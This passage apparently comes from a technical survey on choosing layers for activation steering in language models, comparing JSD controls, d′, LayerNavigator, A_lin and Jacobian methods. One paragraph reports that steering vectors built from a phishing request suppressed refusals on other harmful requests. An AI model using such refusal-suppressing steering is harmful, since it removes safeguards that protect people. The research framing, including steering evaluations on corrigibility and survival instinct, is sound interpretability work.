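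The choice of JSD made little difference to the ranking. When Yan and colleagues used a symmetric form of KL divergence or the total variation distance instead, seven to nine of the top ten layers stayed the same. They then removed the direction associated with a demographic group at a few of the highest-ranked layers. In conversations with Qwen3 8B that hinted at both race and age, removing the race direction at the highest strength lowered the share of race-associated films by 0.128. In their race test on the same model, removing a random direction changed this share by about 0.001. The chosen layers therefore allow some control, but Yan and colleagues did not try the same removal at lower-ranked layers.

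Patching also ranks layers differently from steering. At the final layer, the replaced activation alone determines the next token, so the patched run reproduces the output with hints exactly and scores 1. This high score shows that the activation contains the needed information, but a steering vector added there has almost no layers left to act on it. Patching also replaces the whole activation, while steering adds one fixed direction to it.

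### Random controls with the same divergence

JSD doesn't measure the direction of a change, which makes it useful for setting the strength of a control. Researchers test whether a steering vector does more than disturb the model by comparing it with a random vector, usually of the same length. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that this control is too weak. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions the model uses, so it disturbs the output less than a real vector of the same length. The comparison therefore exaggerates how special the real vector is.

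Ferrara tested whether models can report changes to their own activations at layer 16, and needed a random control as disruptive as the real intervention. Ferrara therefore adjusted the strength of the random direction until its average output JSD matched the intervention's. The match was close in Qwen 2.5 7B, at 0.231 for the random direction and 0.234 for the intervention. It failed in Mistral 7B, where the random direction's JSD was 0.080, about 40% higher than the intervention's 0.057. Reports should always give both values so that readers can check whether the control was fair.

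The same control can help compare layers. Suppose steering raises a behaviour by 24 points at layer 20 and by 20 points at layer 12. Random directions with matching JSD raise it by 15 points at layer 20 and by 3 at layer 12, perhaps because a lenient judge accepts garbled text as the behaviour. Subtracting these increases leaves 9 points at layer 20 and 17 at layer 12 that depend on the vector's direction, so layer 12 is the better choice. Each layer needs several random directions, since a single one may affect the behaviour by chance. This check only accounts for general disruption, not for side effects specific to the steering vector.

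### Following the push through later layers

Morise uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, which avoids the problem of turning activations into probabilities. For each feature, Morise counts how often it is active in two sets of texts and computes the JSD between the two rates. If a feature is active 60% of the time in one set and 10% in the other, its JSD is 0.148. Morise then sums the JSD over all 65,536 features, so the total can be far larger than ln 2.

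As Morise warns, one cannot rank layers by this total, because each layer has its own autoencoder with its own features. A JSD of 3 at one layer and 2 at another does not mean the first layer separates the texts better. One can instead compare how the value changes with the coefficient within a layer.

Morise did this in Llama 3.1 8B by adding a vector for one type of question at layer 16, at a single token. He then measured the divergence between the features at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31 and their usual pattern in questions of that type. At every layer, the divergence followed a roughly U-shaped curve as the coefficient changed, with the lowest point at similar coefficients. The vector's effect therefore stayed directed towards the target through the later layers. The effect on the next token was small, so the vector has to be added at every generated token.

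The choice of layer 16 was based on earlier work that favoured middle layers, not on a comparison of divergences. In a further experiment on Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, Morise steered at layers 20 and 31 and had a judge decide whether each generated question matched the intended type. With the best setting for each type among those that kept the text fluent, layer 31 did better than layer 20 on six of the seven types. Across all seven, the average success rate was 0.95 at layer 31 and 0.87 at layer 20. Finding that the middle layer was weaker required steered runs.

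Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, use KL divergence to tell a useful change from a flattened output. They pass the steering vector itself through the unembedding, which gives a distribution q over the tokens that the vector favours. They then compare the layer's own prediction before steering, p, and after steering, p′:

change = KL(p‖q) − KL(p′‖q)

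A positive value means that steering moved the prediction towards the vector's tokens. Jafari and colleagues chose two runs on Gemma 2 9B, both steered towards Christianity, to illustrate this. The spread of the output over possible tokens was almost identical in both, but the prediction moved towards the vector's tokens only in the run that the judge scored higher, at 0.22 against 0.11. In a broader test, a regression that combined this measure with the spread of the output and the attention patterns explained about half of the variation in two judges' scores on new runs.

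All of these runs steered at layer 12, which is at a relative depth of 0.46 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.29 in Gemma 2 9B. The measure can therefore help detect failed runs at a given layer, but it is unknown whether it would also be higher at better layers. Because it relies on the logit lens, it may be less accurate at early layers, where activations are still very different from the final-layer activations that the unembedding normally takes as input.

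## Scoring layers by how well they separate the training examples

A separation score measures how far apart the positive and negative activations used to compute a steering vector are at each layer, relative to the variation within each group. Computing it doesn't require running the model with steering or, unlike activation JSD, converting activations into probabilities.

### The discriminability index

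The discriminability index, d′ ("d prime"), is the simplest of these scores. Hundia and colleagues took it from Joschka Braun's work and used it to choose the layer. Braun had used it to predict which behaviours respond to steering at one fixed layer of Llama 2 7B Chat.

At each layer, one projects every training activation onto the steering vector, which reduces it to a single number. If P+ stands for the projected positive activations and P− for the negative ones, then

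d′ = |mean(P+) − mean(P−)| / √(½ (var(P+) + var(P−)))

The numerator is the gap between the two class means, and the denominator is the typical spread within a class.

In the toy example from the first section, the steering vector is (2, 1). Its dot products with the activations are 6, 12 and 9 for the positive texts and 1, 6 and 5 for the negative ones. The means are 9 and 4, and the variances are 6 and 4.7, so d′ = 5 / 2.3 = 2.2.

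A wide gap between the classes doesn't separate them well if the activations within each class also vary a lot, as these two invented layers show. The values in the last column are calculated on the assumption that the projections in each class follow a bell curve.

| Layer | Gap | Spread | d′ | Examples on the correct side of the midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 84% |
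| 20 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 69% |

The gap equals the length of the mean-difference vector, so choosing the layer with the longest vector would give layer 20, while d′ is highest at layer 12. Multiplying all the activations at a layer by ten leaves d′ unchanged, so late layers don't score higher just because the residual stream grows. d′ also keeps rising as the two groups move further apart after they stop overlapping, whereas the JSD between their histograms stays at ln 2.

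Using the same examples to compute the direction and to measure the separation along it inflates the score. If 300 positive and 300 negative activations were pure noise, spread evenly over 4096 dimensions, their means would still differ by chance, and d′ along that difference would be about √(2 × 4096 / 300) = 5.2. The inflation should be much smaller for real activations, because they vary mostly along far fewer directions and the two texts of a pair share much of their noise. But it may differ between layers and so change their order. Projecting held-out texts onto the direction instead removes the inflation and requires one unsteered pass per text.

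### LayerNavigator's score

*LayerNavigator*, from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, ranks layers by the sum of two terms:

S = D + C

In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026), D measures how well the positive and negative activations separate, and C measures how consistently individual contrastive pairs align with the overall steering direction. By default, the method first converts the activations to z-scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

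Consistency (C) can differ between two layers that look identical along the steering vector. Suppose that at one layer every pair differs by (4, 0). At another layer, half the pairs differ by (4, 3) and half by (4, −3). The mean difference is (4, 0) at both layers, and if the projections onto it also match, d′ is the same. But the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the mean, which is one possible measure of consistency, is 1 at the first layer and 0.8 at the second. The single vector (4, 0) therefore describes the pairs better at the first layer.

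Because S is a plain sum, a layer with mediocre separation can still rank first if its pairs agree closely. Robertson and colleagues used only the agreement between pairs to narrow their search.

LayerNavigator aligned models with the target behaviours better than existing selection strategies did in the paper's own experiments. It is mainly meant for choosing several layers to steer together, where testing every combination is impractical, but its top-ranked layer can also be used when steering only one.

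### A threshold instead of a ranking

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use separation to exclude layers instead of ranking them. At each layer, they use the steering vector as a classifier on the same examples that produced it, and they steer at every layer where the F1 score exceeds 0.7. The F1 score combines two kinds of error:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of positive examples the classifier labels correctly, FP is the number of negative examples it labels as positive, and FN is the number of positive examples it labels as negative. With 100 examples in each class, if TP is 80 and FP is 30, then FN is 20 and the score is 160 / (160 + 30 + 20) = 0.76, so the layer passes.

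This threshold is low. A classifier that labels every example positive scores 0.67 when the two classes are equal in size. If 60% of the examples are positive, it scores 0.75 and passes without separating the classes at all. This could happen in practice because Vogels and colleagues form their classes from prompts where the model already shows the behaviour and prompts where it does not, and those groups may differ in size. Anyone who uses this threshold should balance the classes first.

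They also varied the threshold on Gemma 2 2B with five datasets. Steering weakened once the threshold rose above about 0.8, which they attribute to the smaller number of interventions. Because their method steers at every layer that meets the threshold, we can't tell from this result whether a layer with an F1 of 0.9 is a better single choice than one with 0.75.

### How much of the best layer's effect d′ recovers

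*Sweep Less, Steer More*, the November 2026 paper by Hundia and colleagues, contains the most direct test of a separation score for choosing one layer. They steered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B on five behaviours: sycophancy, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct and myopic reward (a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later). A full sweep of layers 10 to 31 at five coefficients served as the reference. They compared it with two shortcuts:

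- Steer only at the layer with the highest d′, which takes 5 runs instead of 110.
- Steer at the three layers with the highest d′ and keep the one with the best validation accuracy, which takes 15 runs.

Both shortcuts still use validation questions to choose the coefficient. For each behaviour and model, the researchers computed how much of the possible improvement the shortcut achieved:

recovery = (accuracy at chosen layer − unsteered accuracy) / (accuracy at best layer − unsteered accuracy)

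On multiple-choice questions, the median recovery was 83% for the single top layer and 97% for the best of the top three. A selection of the test accuracies shows how much the cases differ:

| Behaviour and model | Unsteered | Top d′ layer | Best of top three | Best layer in full sweep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic reward, Gemma | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Corrigibility, Qwen | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
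| Hallucination, Gemma | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Hallucination, Llama | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Sycophancy, Llama | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The paper reports how much improvement d′ recovered, not how often it found the best layer, but its accuracies show that the top d′ layer matched the best layer's test score in 5 of the 15 cases. The best of the top three did so in 7. In the remaining cases, the loss was often small. With 50 test questions, a difference of 0.02 is one question, so the apparent harm to Llama's sycophancy score comes from two questions. The shortfall on hallucination, 0.18 to 0.32 for the top layer, is too large to be explained by one or two questions.

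*Predictable Steering*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers (Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues), tested d′ on Gemma 2 9B alone and reported that it reliably identifies the optimal layer for five multiple-choice behaviours. The newer results for this model are weaker. The layer with the highest d′ matched the best layer for myopic reward, but fell 0.02 to 0.24 short of the best layer on the other four behaviours.

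For free-form answers, the method's success depends on which token positions supply the activations. Hundia and colleagues used system prompts to ask each model for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that showed its opposite. They then built vectors in three ways and had GPT-4o-mini judge the steered answers. They excluded any combination of layer and coefficient where 4 or more of 32 answers were not fluent.

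| Activations used for the vector | Median recovery, top d′ layer | Median recovery, best of top three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over the whole answer | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt, before the answer | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

Testing the three layers with the highest d′ is a precaution that takes little compute in all three cases. On 32 validation prompts, it requires 480 generated answers instead of the 3,520 in a full sweep. It can still select a layer that scores far below the best one. With vectors from the last prompt token, hallucination in Llama scored 0.44 at the top d′ layer, 0.60 at the best of the top three, and 0.97 at the best layer overall.

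The test compares d′ with the full sweep and with no steering, but not with a fixed middle layer, so d′ may be no better than that simpler rule. The search also started at layer 10, so it is unclear whether d′ would avoid poor early layers without that restriction. This matters most for free-form pairs, whose positive and negative answers may differ in length or tone, because even a layer that represents only such surface features could then separate them.

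### Why a layer that separates well can steer badly

The main objection to all these scores is that a layer can represent the difference between two kinds of text without being a good place to change it. For example, the toy output matrix from the first section computes a logit difference of 1 × (first coordinate) − 0.5 × (second coordinate). If the positive and negative activations differ along (1, 2), d′ can be arbitrarily high, but adding any multiple of (1, 2) leaves the logit difference unchanged, because 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.

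In a real model, the layers above the injection layer take the place of this matrix. The linear probes in *Stories in Space* had this problem at layer 9.

d′ also leaves out how large the push is relative to the residual stream, which can differ between two layers with the same gap and spread. Hundia and colleagues reduced this problem by testing several coefficients at each layer.

Their hallucination results show that clean separation does not guarantee a good layer for steering. For hallucination, corrigibility and myopic reward, the highest d′ in each model was roughly 5 to 10, compared with 1.7 to 2.5 for survival instinct and sycophancy. Yet choosing the layer by d′ worked worst for hallucination, while in Qwen it matched the best layer for both survival instinct and sycophancy.

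A direct test of LayerNavigator gave a similar result. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) steered Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B on six traits from LayerNavigator's own evaluation. They used yes/no questions and computed the vectors from 700 examples per trait. The table compares LayerNavigator's top-ranked layer with the single layer that turned out to work best. Each number is the change, in percentage points, in the average probability of the answer that shows the trait, measured on 100 test questions.

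| Trait | Llama, LayerNavigator | Llama, best layer | Aya, LayerNavigator | Aya, best layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in its own consciousness | +2.8 | +7.5 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| Christianity | +9.7 | +9.7 | +2.7 | +2.7 |
| Desire to create allies | +0.5 | +9.1 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Desire to maximise its impact | +5.2 | +5.8 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Conscientiousness | +3.1 | +5.2 | +0.8 | +5.1 |
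| Desire for cognitive enhancement | +0.6 | +9.2 | −1.0 | +0.7 |
| Average | +3.7 | +7.8 | +0.3 | +1.9 |

On average, steering at the layer LayerNavigator chose achieved about half of the possible gain on Llama and about 15% on Aya, where it made three of the six traits slightly less likely. Aya had little room for improvement because it already gave the trait's answer a probability of at least 0.99 on 80% of the questions. But on Llama, steering at the chosen layer fell well short of the possible gain for three traits, which is hard to explain unless separation and steering effect peak at different layers.

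The comparison is slightly unfair to LayerNavigator because Nelwan and Wicaksono chose the best layer using the same test questions they scored it on, which inflates that layer's result. They also steered with α = 1 at every layer, so a layer that needed a larger coefficient would look worse than it is. Their figures do not show that d′ is better than LayerNavigator, because Hundia and colleagues used other models and tuned the coefficient at each layer.

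Separation scores cannot be used to choose the injection layer when it differs from the source layer. They measure how well the source layer separates the examples, so a vector from layer 13 has the same d′ wherever it is added. Measures of a layer's connection to the output are meant to supply the missing information. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes one such measure.

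### When the training texts change wording

If a score measures a real property of the behaviour, small changes to the training texts should not move its chosen layer far. Le and Le tested this for LayerNavigator in June 2026, using five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters (four Qwen models and Llama 3.2 3B) and six personas, each with 800 training questions. They edited every training question with three automatic methods: swapping in synonyms, altering characters, and replacing words with ones to which a language model assigned high probability. They then recomputed the vectors and the scores.

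They repeated this for four kinds of steering vector: mean differences, the main direction of variation in the activations (PCA), the direction of a trained classifier, and ODESteer, which adjusts its push to the current activation in several small steps. They also steered at every layer to find which one actually worked best. The table gives medians, in layers, over the 30 combinations of model and persona. The results for edited texts are averages over the three editing methods.

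| Kind of vector | Shift in the chosen layer | Distance from the best layer, original texts | Distance from the best layer, edited texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Trained classifier | 4 | 1.5 | 5 |
| PCA | 12 | 8.5 | 12 |
| ODESteer | 3 | 2 | 11 |

On the original texts, LayerNavigator did fairly well with mean-difference vectors. It picked the best layer in only 4 of 30 cases, but came within one layer of it in 17. It is unreliable with PCA vectors, for which its choice was often poor even before any editing.

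Editing typically moved the chosen layer by about four positions for mean-difference vectors, and by 11 at most. Le and Le give a maximum shift of 17 in their summary, but their detailed results include larger average shifts. The chosen layer moved by 20 positions on three personas for PCA vectors in the largest model, and by 21 on one persona for classifier vectors in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has only 28 layers.

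The top-scoring layer can shift a lot even when the scores hardly change. The classifier vectors kept the overall shape of the score curve most reliably, but their top layer still typically moved by four positions. Several layers probably had almost the same score, so a slight change reordered them. The top three and top five layers also changed considerably in most cases, so looking at more layers did not solve the problem.

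It is harder to tell whether the change of layer made steering worse. The study reports a large loss of steering, but in a different experiment, which edited the test questions and kept the vector and layer fixed, so the choice of layer cannot explain the loss. In Qwen3 14B, for example, the average probability of the religious persona's answer fell from 0.88 to 0.23 with mean-difference vectors.

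The results with edited training texts are less alarming. On ordinary questions, the new vectors mostly worked about as well as the original ones at the same layer. On edited questions, mean-difference and PCA vectors from edited texts often did better than the originals in the medium and large models when applied at the right layer. LayerNavigator often picked a different layer, which lost some of this benefit. Le and Le measured how many layers separated the chosen layer from the best one, not how much steering effect was lost, which depends on how sharply the effect drops away from the best layer.

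In a few cases, the best layer is poorly defined. With mean-difference vectors in the largest model, the layer LayerNavigator selected for conscientiousness was 23 layers away from the best one on the original texts. But the unsteered model already gave the persona's answer an average probability of 0.94, so no layer could add more than 0.06. With only 100 test questions, the top-scoring layer could easily have come first by chance.

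The edits were also much harsher than ordinary rewording. Each method searched for the changes that most reduced the steered probability of the persona's answer, while limiting how much the meaning could change. Real users' typing errors and paraphrases are not optimised this way, so they would probably move the chosen layer less.

One can check whether a separation score is stable by repeatedly drawing a random half of the stored contrastive pairs, recomputing the vector and score at each layer, and noting which layer ranks first. If the top layer is always 14 or 15, the choice does not depend on a few examples, though that layer may still be a poor place to steer. If the top layer varies between 12 and 22, the score cannot rank those layers, and a short sweep across that range is a safer way to choose.

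## Predicting the layer from its connection to the output

Separation scores such as d′ and LayerNavigator's don't measure what happens above the source layer. Other criteria are meant to estimate whether adding a steering vector will produce the intended words after passing through the remaining layers and the output matrix. In April 2026, Billa proposed one that needs no steered runs.

The measure applies the logit lens to prompts with a single correct next token, such as "Paris is the capital of". At each layer ℓ, it is the share of prompts for which the lens already ranks the correct token first:

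A_lin(ℓ) = prompts with the correct token on top at layer ℓ / all prompts

If the lens ranks the correct token first on 90 of 200 prompts, A_lin is 0.45. Guessing would score almost zero because the vocabulary is so large (about 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2 2B). One forward pass per prompt, without steering, is enough to compute A_lin for every layer.

Billa adds two supporting measures and calls the three the Linear Accessibility Profile. The first, A_mlp, is computed like A_lin, except that a small trained network corrects each activation before it reaches the unembedding. A high A_mlp with a low A_lin suggests that the layer holds the information in a form the unembedding cannot use directly. The second measures how much small random perturbations change the logits.

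The main experiments used five families of prompts on Gemma 2 2B: arithmetic, geography, sequences (such as days of the week), word transformations (such as opposites) and analogies. Billa numbers the model's 26 layers from 0. In all five families, A_lin was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

### The readout argument and its three regimes

Let C stand for the model's final normalisation and unembedding. Adding a steering vector v to a layer's activation h then gives

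C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v)

The equation is approximate because normalisation rescales the whole sum. C(v) shows which tokens the vector promotes, so steering should work when the target token ranks near the top of C(v). For a vector between "Europe" and "Asia", the target token ranked third, and steering raised its probability by 0.198. For a vector between "even" and "odd", more than 13,000 tokens ranked above the target, and its probability hardly changed.

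From this argument, Billa derives three regimes:

| Regime | A_mlp | A_lin | Billa's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept absent | Low | Low | No steering method works |
| Present but not aligned with the output | High | Low | Mean-difference vectors fail, but nonlinear methods may work |
| Aligned with the output | High | High | Mean-difference vectors work |

The argument is weakest at early and middle layers, because later layers also respond to the push. With the toy output matrix, a push of (1, 2) has no direct effect on the logit difference. But if a later layer responds by adding (1, −1), the total shift becomes (2, 1) and the logit difference rises by 1.5. The J-lens includes such responses, while the logit lens ignores them. A_lin therefore tends to favour late layers, where little processing remains.

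The prediction for the first regime is too strong, because the vector that Sinii and colleagues trained for mathematical reasoning worked even at layer 0, where the concept can hardly be present yet.

The second regime is hard to identify with certainty. A_mlp reached 0.91 for sequences at layer 5, but the correction network has about 2.4 million parameters and may have learned to compute the answer from the question. In that case, a high A_mlp shows only that the layer represents the question.

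*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) links a failure in medical reasoning to Billa's framework. Llama 3.1 8B answered some exam questions correctly in most attempts but sometimes reasoned its way to a wrong answer. A classifier recognised these failures from the activations with 71.6% accuracy, yet none of 29 steering configurations corrected them on a set of 1,273 questions. The example fits the second regime only loosely, because the signal was weak. Always guessing the more common class would have scored 66.7%. Liu also explains the unsuccessful steering differently, by an overlap that A_lin does not measure. The direction for this failure overlaps heavily with the general direction between right and wrong answers, so a push along it disturbs the reasoning that the task needs.

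### How well the measure found the best layer

Billa chose one target token per family, such as "Spanish" for geography, and computed the mean difference between prompts with that answer and the rest. He then added this vector to the other prompts, one layer at a time, and measured the rise in the target's probability. The table shows how closely this steering effect followed A_lin across the 26 layers.

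| Family | Correlation with steering effect | Partial correlation, controlling for depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word transformation | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Sequence | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Analogy | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Geography | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| All five pooled | 0.78 | 0.51 |

The partial correlation matters because A_lin and the steering effect both rise with depth and would therefore correlate even if neither influenced the other. The pooled value falls from 0.78 to 0.51, and the value for geography is no longer statistically significant. The two columns are not strictly comparable because the first uses ranks and the second uses raw values.

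Even the partial correlation probably overstates how well A_lin predicts the steering effect. It removes only a linear trend, while A_lin stays at zero for most of the model and then rises steeply. Any other quantity with that shape would also correlate well. In three of the five families, sensitivity to random pushes, which contain no information about the target, correlated more strongly with the steering effect than A_lin did (negatively, from −0.83 to −0.99).

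For someone choosing a layer, the effect at the recommended layer is more useful to know than a correlation. The next table compares how much the target's probability rises at the best of all 26 layers and at layers chosen by three rules.

| Family | Best layer | Highest A_lin | Always layer 24 | Most accurate trained probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
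| Word transformation | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogy | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Choosing the layer by A_lin gave the best layer or one almost as good in every family, but only because Billa excluded the last layer. With that layer included, A_lin would select it for geography, where steering at it achieved 0.1% of the possible effect. Always steering at layer 24, the second to last, requires no measurement and achieved at least 79% of the best effect in every family. So most of the benefit on these tasks comes from steering at a late layer, and using A_lin to choose the exact layer adds a little. The results for word transformations and analogies are also fragile, because their vectors came from only four and three prompts with the target answer, respectively.

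The trained probes, which were logistic regression classifiers, scored above 93% at every layer, including layers where steering did nothing. This is Billa's main argument that being able to read a concept at a layer is not enough for steering to work there. The sequence result supports this, but on arithmetic, steering at the probe's layer achieved 87% of the best effect. The accuracy is also less impressive if the probes separated target prompts from the others, as Billa's explanation implies. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, so always choosing the other class would be right 98% of the time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about d′, which does not saturate in this way.

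A more accurate reading of the intermediate layers did not help either. Billa tried a tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer to bring that layer's predictions closer to the final ones. Steering at the layers it chose achieved 100% of the best effect for geography and 88% for word transformations, but only 47% for sequences, 8% for analogies and slightly below 0% for arithmetic.

### Factual answers needed late layers

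At layer 13, the middle of Gemma 2 2B, steering raised the target's probability by 0.006 for arithmetic and did not measurably raise it for the other four families. Billa then checked whether the same pattern held for written completions by testing whether a vector would turn London answers into Paris ones. The vector came from 20 prompts whose answer was "Paris" and 20 whose answer was "London".

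| Model | Layer | Relative depth | A_lin | Effect on completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 0.50 | 0 | None |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 0.85 | 0.20 | Redirected to Paris |
| OLMo 2 1B Instruct | 8 | 0.50 | 0 | None |
| OLMo 2 1B Instruct | 13 | 0.81 | 0.60 | Redirected to Paris |

At layer 22, for instance, Gemma's output placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". Larger models also represent such answers in late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, A_lin peaked more than three quarters of the way through the model for all five families.

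A fixed middle layer is therefore a poor choice for changing a one-word factual answer. However, Billa did not tune the coefficient at each layer, so the results may understate how well the middle layer can work.

### Effect per unit of side effect

Billa also measured side effects as the KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions on 50 unrelated prompts, then divided the rise in the target's probability by this divergence. For sequences, the ratio was 1.31 at the layer with the highest A_lin and 0 at the middle layer. For arithmetic, the ratios were 0.84 and 0.09, respectively.

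These ratios are higher at the late layers, but they mostly repeat the previous result, since a layer with no effect has a ratio of zero however small its side effects are. They also don't show how large the side effects were. Dividing the effects by the ratios gives a KL divergence of 0.12 for sequences, 0.29 for arithmetic and about 0.46 for word transformations and analogies. All four exceed the limit of 0.1 that Siu and colleagues used. A fair comparison would tune the steering at each layer to produce the same divergence.

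### Whether a concept can be steered at all

A_lin may be more useful for deciding whether to attempt steering than for choosing the layer. Billa built 25 families with two possible answers each, such as "metal" or "wood", and the same number of templates. On five models, the highest A_lin at any layer correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. The correlation was not significant for the five original families, which differ in format and number of answers.

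Part of this strong result comes from concepts for which both numbers are close to zero. Among families whose A_lin exceeded 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 on three models, but only about 0.5 on Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B. Billa's rule of thumb is that steering will have a negligible effect if A_lin stays below 0.05 at every layer, and is probably worth trying if A_lin exceeds 0.1 at any layer.

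A_lin can be low because the model lacks the knowledge to answer the prompt, which a better vector or another layer would not fix. On prompts that Gemma answered wrongly, A_lin was at most 0.17 even at the best layer.

### Why personas can still favour middle layers

A_lin requires a correct next token, which broad behaviours don't have. A sycophantic answer can begin with hundreds of words, and most of its sycophancy may come several sentences later. Billa suggests averaging A_lin over the tokens of an answer or counting a set of related tokens, but did not test either method systematically. For refusal, the one broad behaviour in the paper, Billa used a separation score instead of A_lin. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, that score was already 0.99 at the middle layer, and steering worked from there to the end of the model.

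To replace "London" with "Paris", a vector only has to raise one token's score at one position, and adding it at a late layer does this directly. A persona vector has to affect many words, each chosen to suit its context. Adding it at a middle layer can do this because the later layers combine its effect with the context.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested whether a steering vector has to be aligned with the output. They steered three models from calling one software tool to calling another, for 210 ordered pairs of tools. They then removed from each vector every part that directly raised the score of a tool's name. At the last layer, at most 2 of the 210 pairs still switched. At the middle layer where the full vector most outperformed a vector that only raised the name's score, 92 to 100% of the switches still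 happened. The vector therefore has to be aligned with the output at the last layer, but alignment hardly matters at that middle layer, which contradicts the general form of Billa's prediction.

At the coefficient used for this comparison, steering at the last layer switched more calls than steering at the middle layer, so the experiment doesn't show that the middle layer is the better choice. But Wu and colleagues added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, so steering at the last layer could change only the first token of the answer. That meant it could not switch a call from get_weather to get_news, because both names start with the same token. With stronger steering at the middle layer, Gemma 3 4B switched between tools whose names share a first token in 24 of 36 trials, although Qwen 3 4B never did and Llama 3.1 8B did so only twice.

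Results from vectors trained for long reasoning are also evidence against a general rule favouring late layers. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained fixed vectors to reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The vectors worked well at low and middle layers but worse near the output. When the researchers let the steering strength depend on each token's activation, performance improved at all four late layers they tested. A control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not produce this improvement. This suggests that steering at late layers can help with reasoning if it adapts to the context, which a fixed vector cannot do.

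So A_lin is a sensible guide when the goal of steering is to change a single known token. When the goal is a persona or a style, an A_lin of zero at the middle layers is not a reason to exclude them from a sweep.

### Jacobians between pairs of layers

Jacobians, which the J-lens also uses, take the later layers into account. For a source layer s and any later target layer t, the Jacobian J gives the approximate effect of a small push v at s:

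change at layer t ≈ J v

Suppose J triples the first coordinate of a push and leaves the second unchanged, so a push of (1, 0) arrives as (3, 0). The direction that J stretches most, here (1, 0), is the top right singular vector of J. It can serve as a steering vector, and computing it requires no contrastive pairs.

Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, find the top few of these directions without computing the whole matrix. They start from random directions and repeatedly apply J and its transpose, until the directions that J stretches most dominate. This takes about 15 forward passes per pair of layers. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so mapping them all for one prompt takes about 7,400 passes.

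Across seven tests of behaviours relevant to AI risk on Qwen3 14B, the resulting vectors steered more strongly than CAA vectors and transferred better from one test to another. So did vectors from MELBO, another layer-to-layer method, which trains a vector to change a later layer as much as possible. MELBO was slightly better on written answers but needed much more compute. The map of layer pairs for a single phishing email request also produced vectors that suppressed refusal on some other kinds of harmful request.

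These results support the Jacobian as a source of vectors more than as a way to choose the layer for an existing one. The map shows where the model amplifies some direction, which may not be the direction of the behaviour someone wants to change. A layer could have a very large top singular value even if adding a sycophancy vector there has little effect on the output. The method also finds each direction only up to its sign, so both signs need testing.

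With a mean-difference vector for each layer, one could instead apply the J-lens to each vector to see which tokens adding it would favour. This would correct the main weakness of the readout argument at early and middle layers. However, the prediction would hold only when the added vector is small, and one would still have to compare the predicted layers with those found by a sweep.

### Which layers read an instruction

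A prompt can produce many of the same behaviours as a steering vector, so the layers where an instruction takes effect may also be good places to steer. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, find these layers from the model's attention:

1. Put an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" in front of 200 prompts.
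2. For each attention head, add up the attention that the token used for the vector pays to the instruction.
3. Shuffle that token's attention over the earlier positions 500 times, and count the result as significant if about 1% of the shuffles or fewer give the instruction as much attention.
4. Average the significant results over all heads and prompts to get the layer's concept enrichment score.

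With 32 heads and 200 prompts, each layer has 6,400 such tests. If 1,600 are significant, its score is 0.25.

The complete method successfully steered about 95% of 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, while earlier methods steered less than half. The layer scores did not contribute to this result, because the researchers steered every layer except the first. Choosing a better token for the activations raised the success rate from 49% to 78%, and replacing yes/no training labels with the amount of attention raised it to 95%.

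They tested the layer scores separately, on 25 concepts. Steering the highest-scoring layers worked much better than steering the same number of the lowest-scoring ones. However, steering all layers was best for Llama 3.1 8B, and steering about 70 of the 80 layers was best for Llama 3.3 70B, although steering about half of them worked almost as well. The score can therefore identify layers to leave out of a large set, but the test does not show that the highest-scoring layer is the best single layer to steer. They also took the best result over all coefficients for each question, so they did not compare the layers' side effects.

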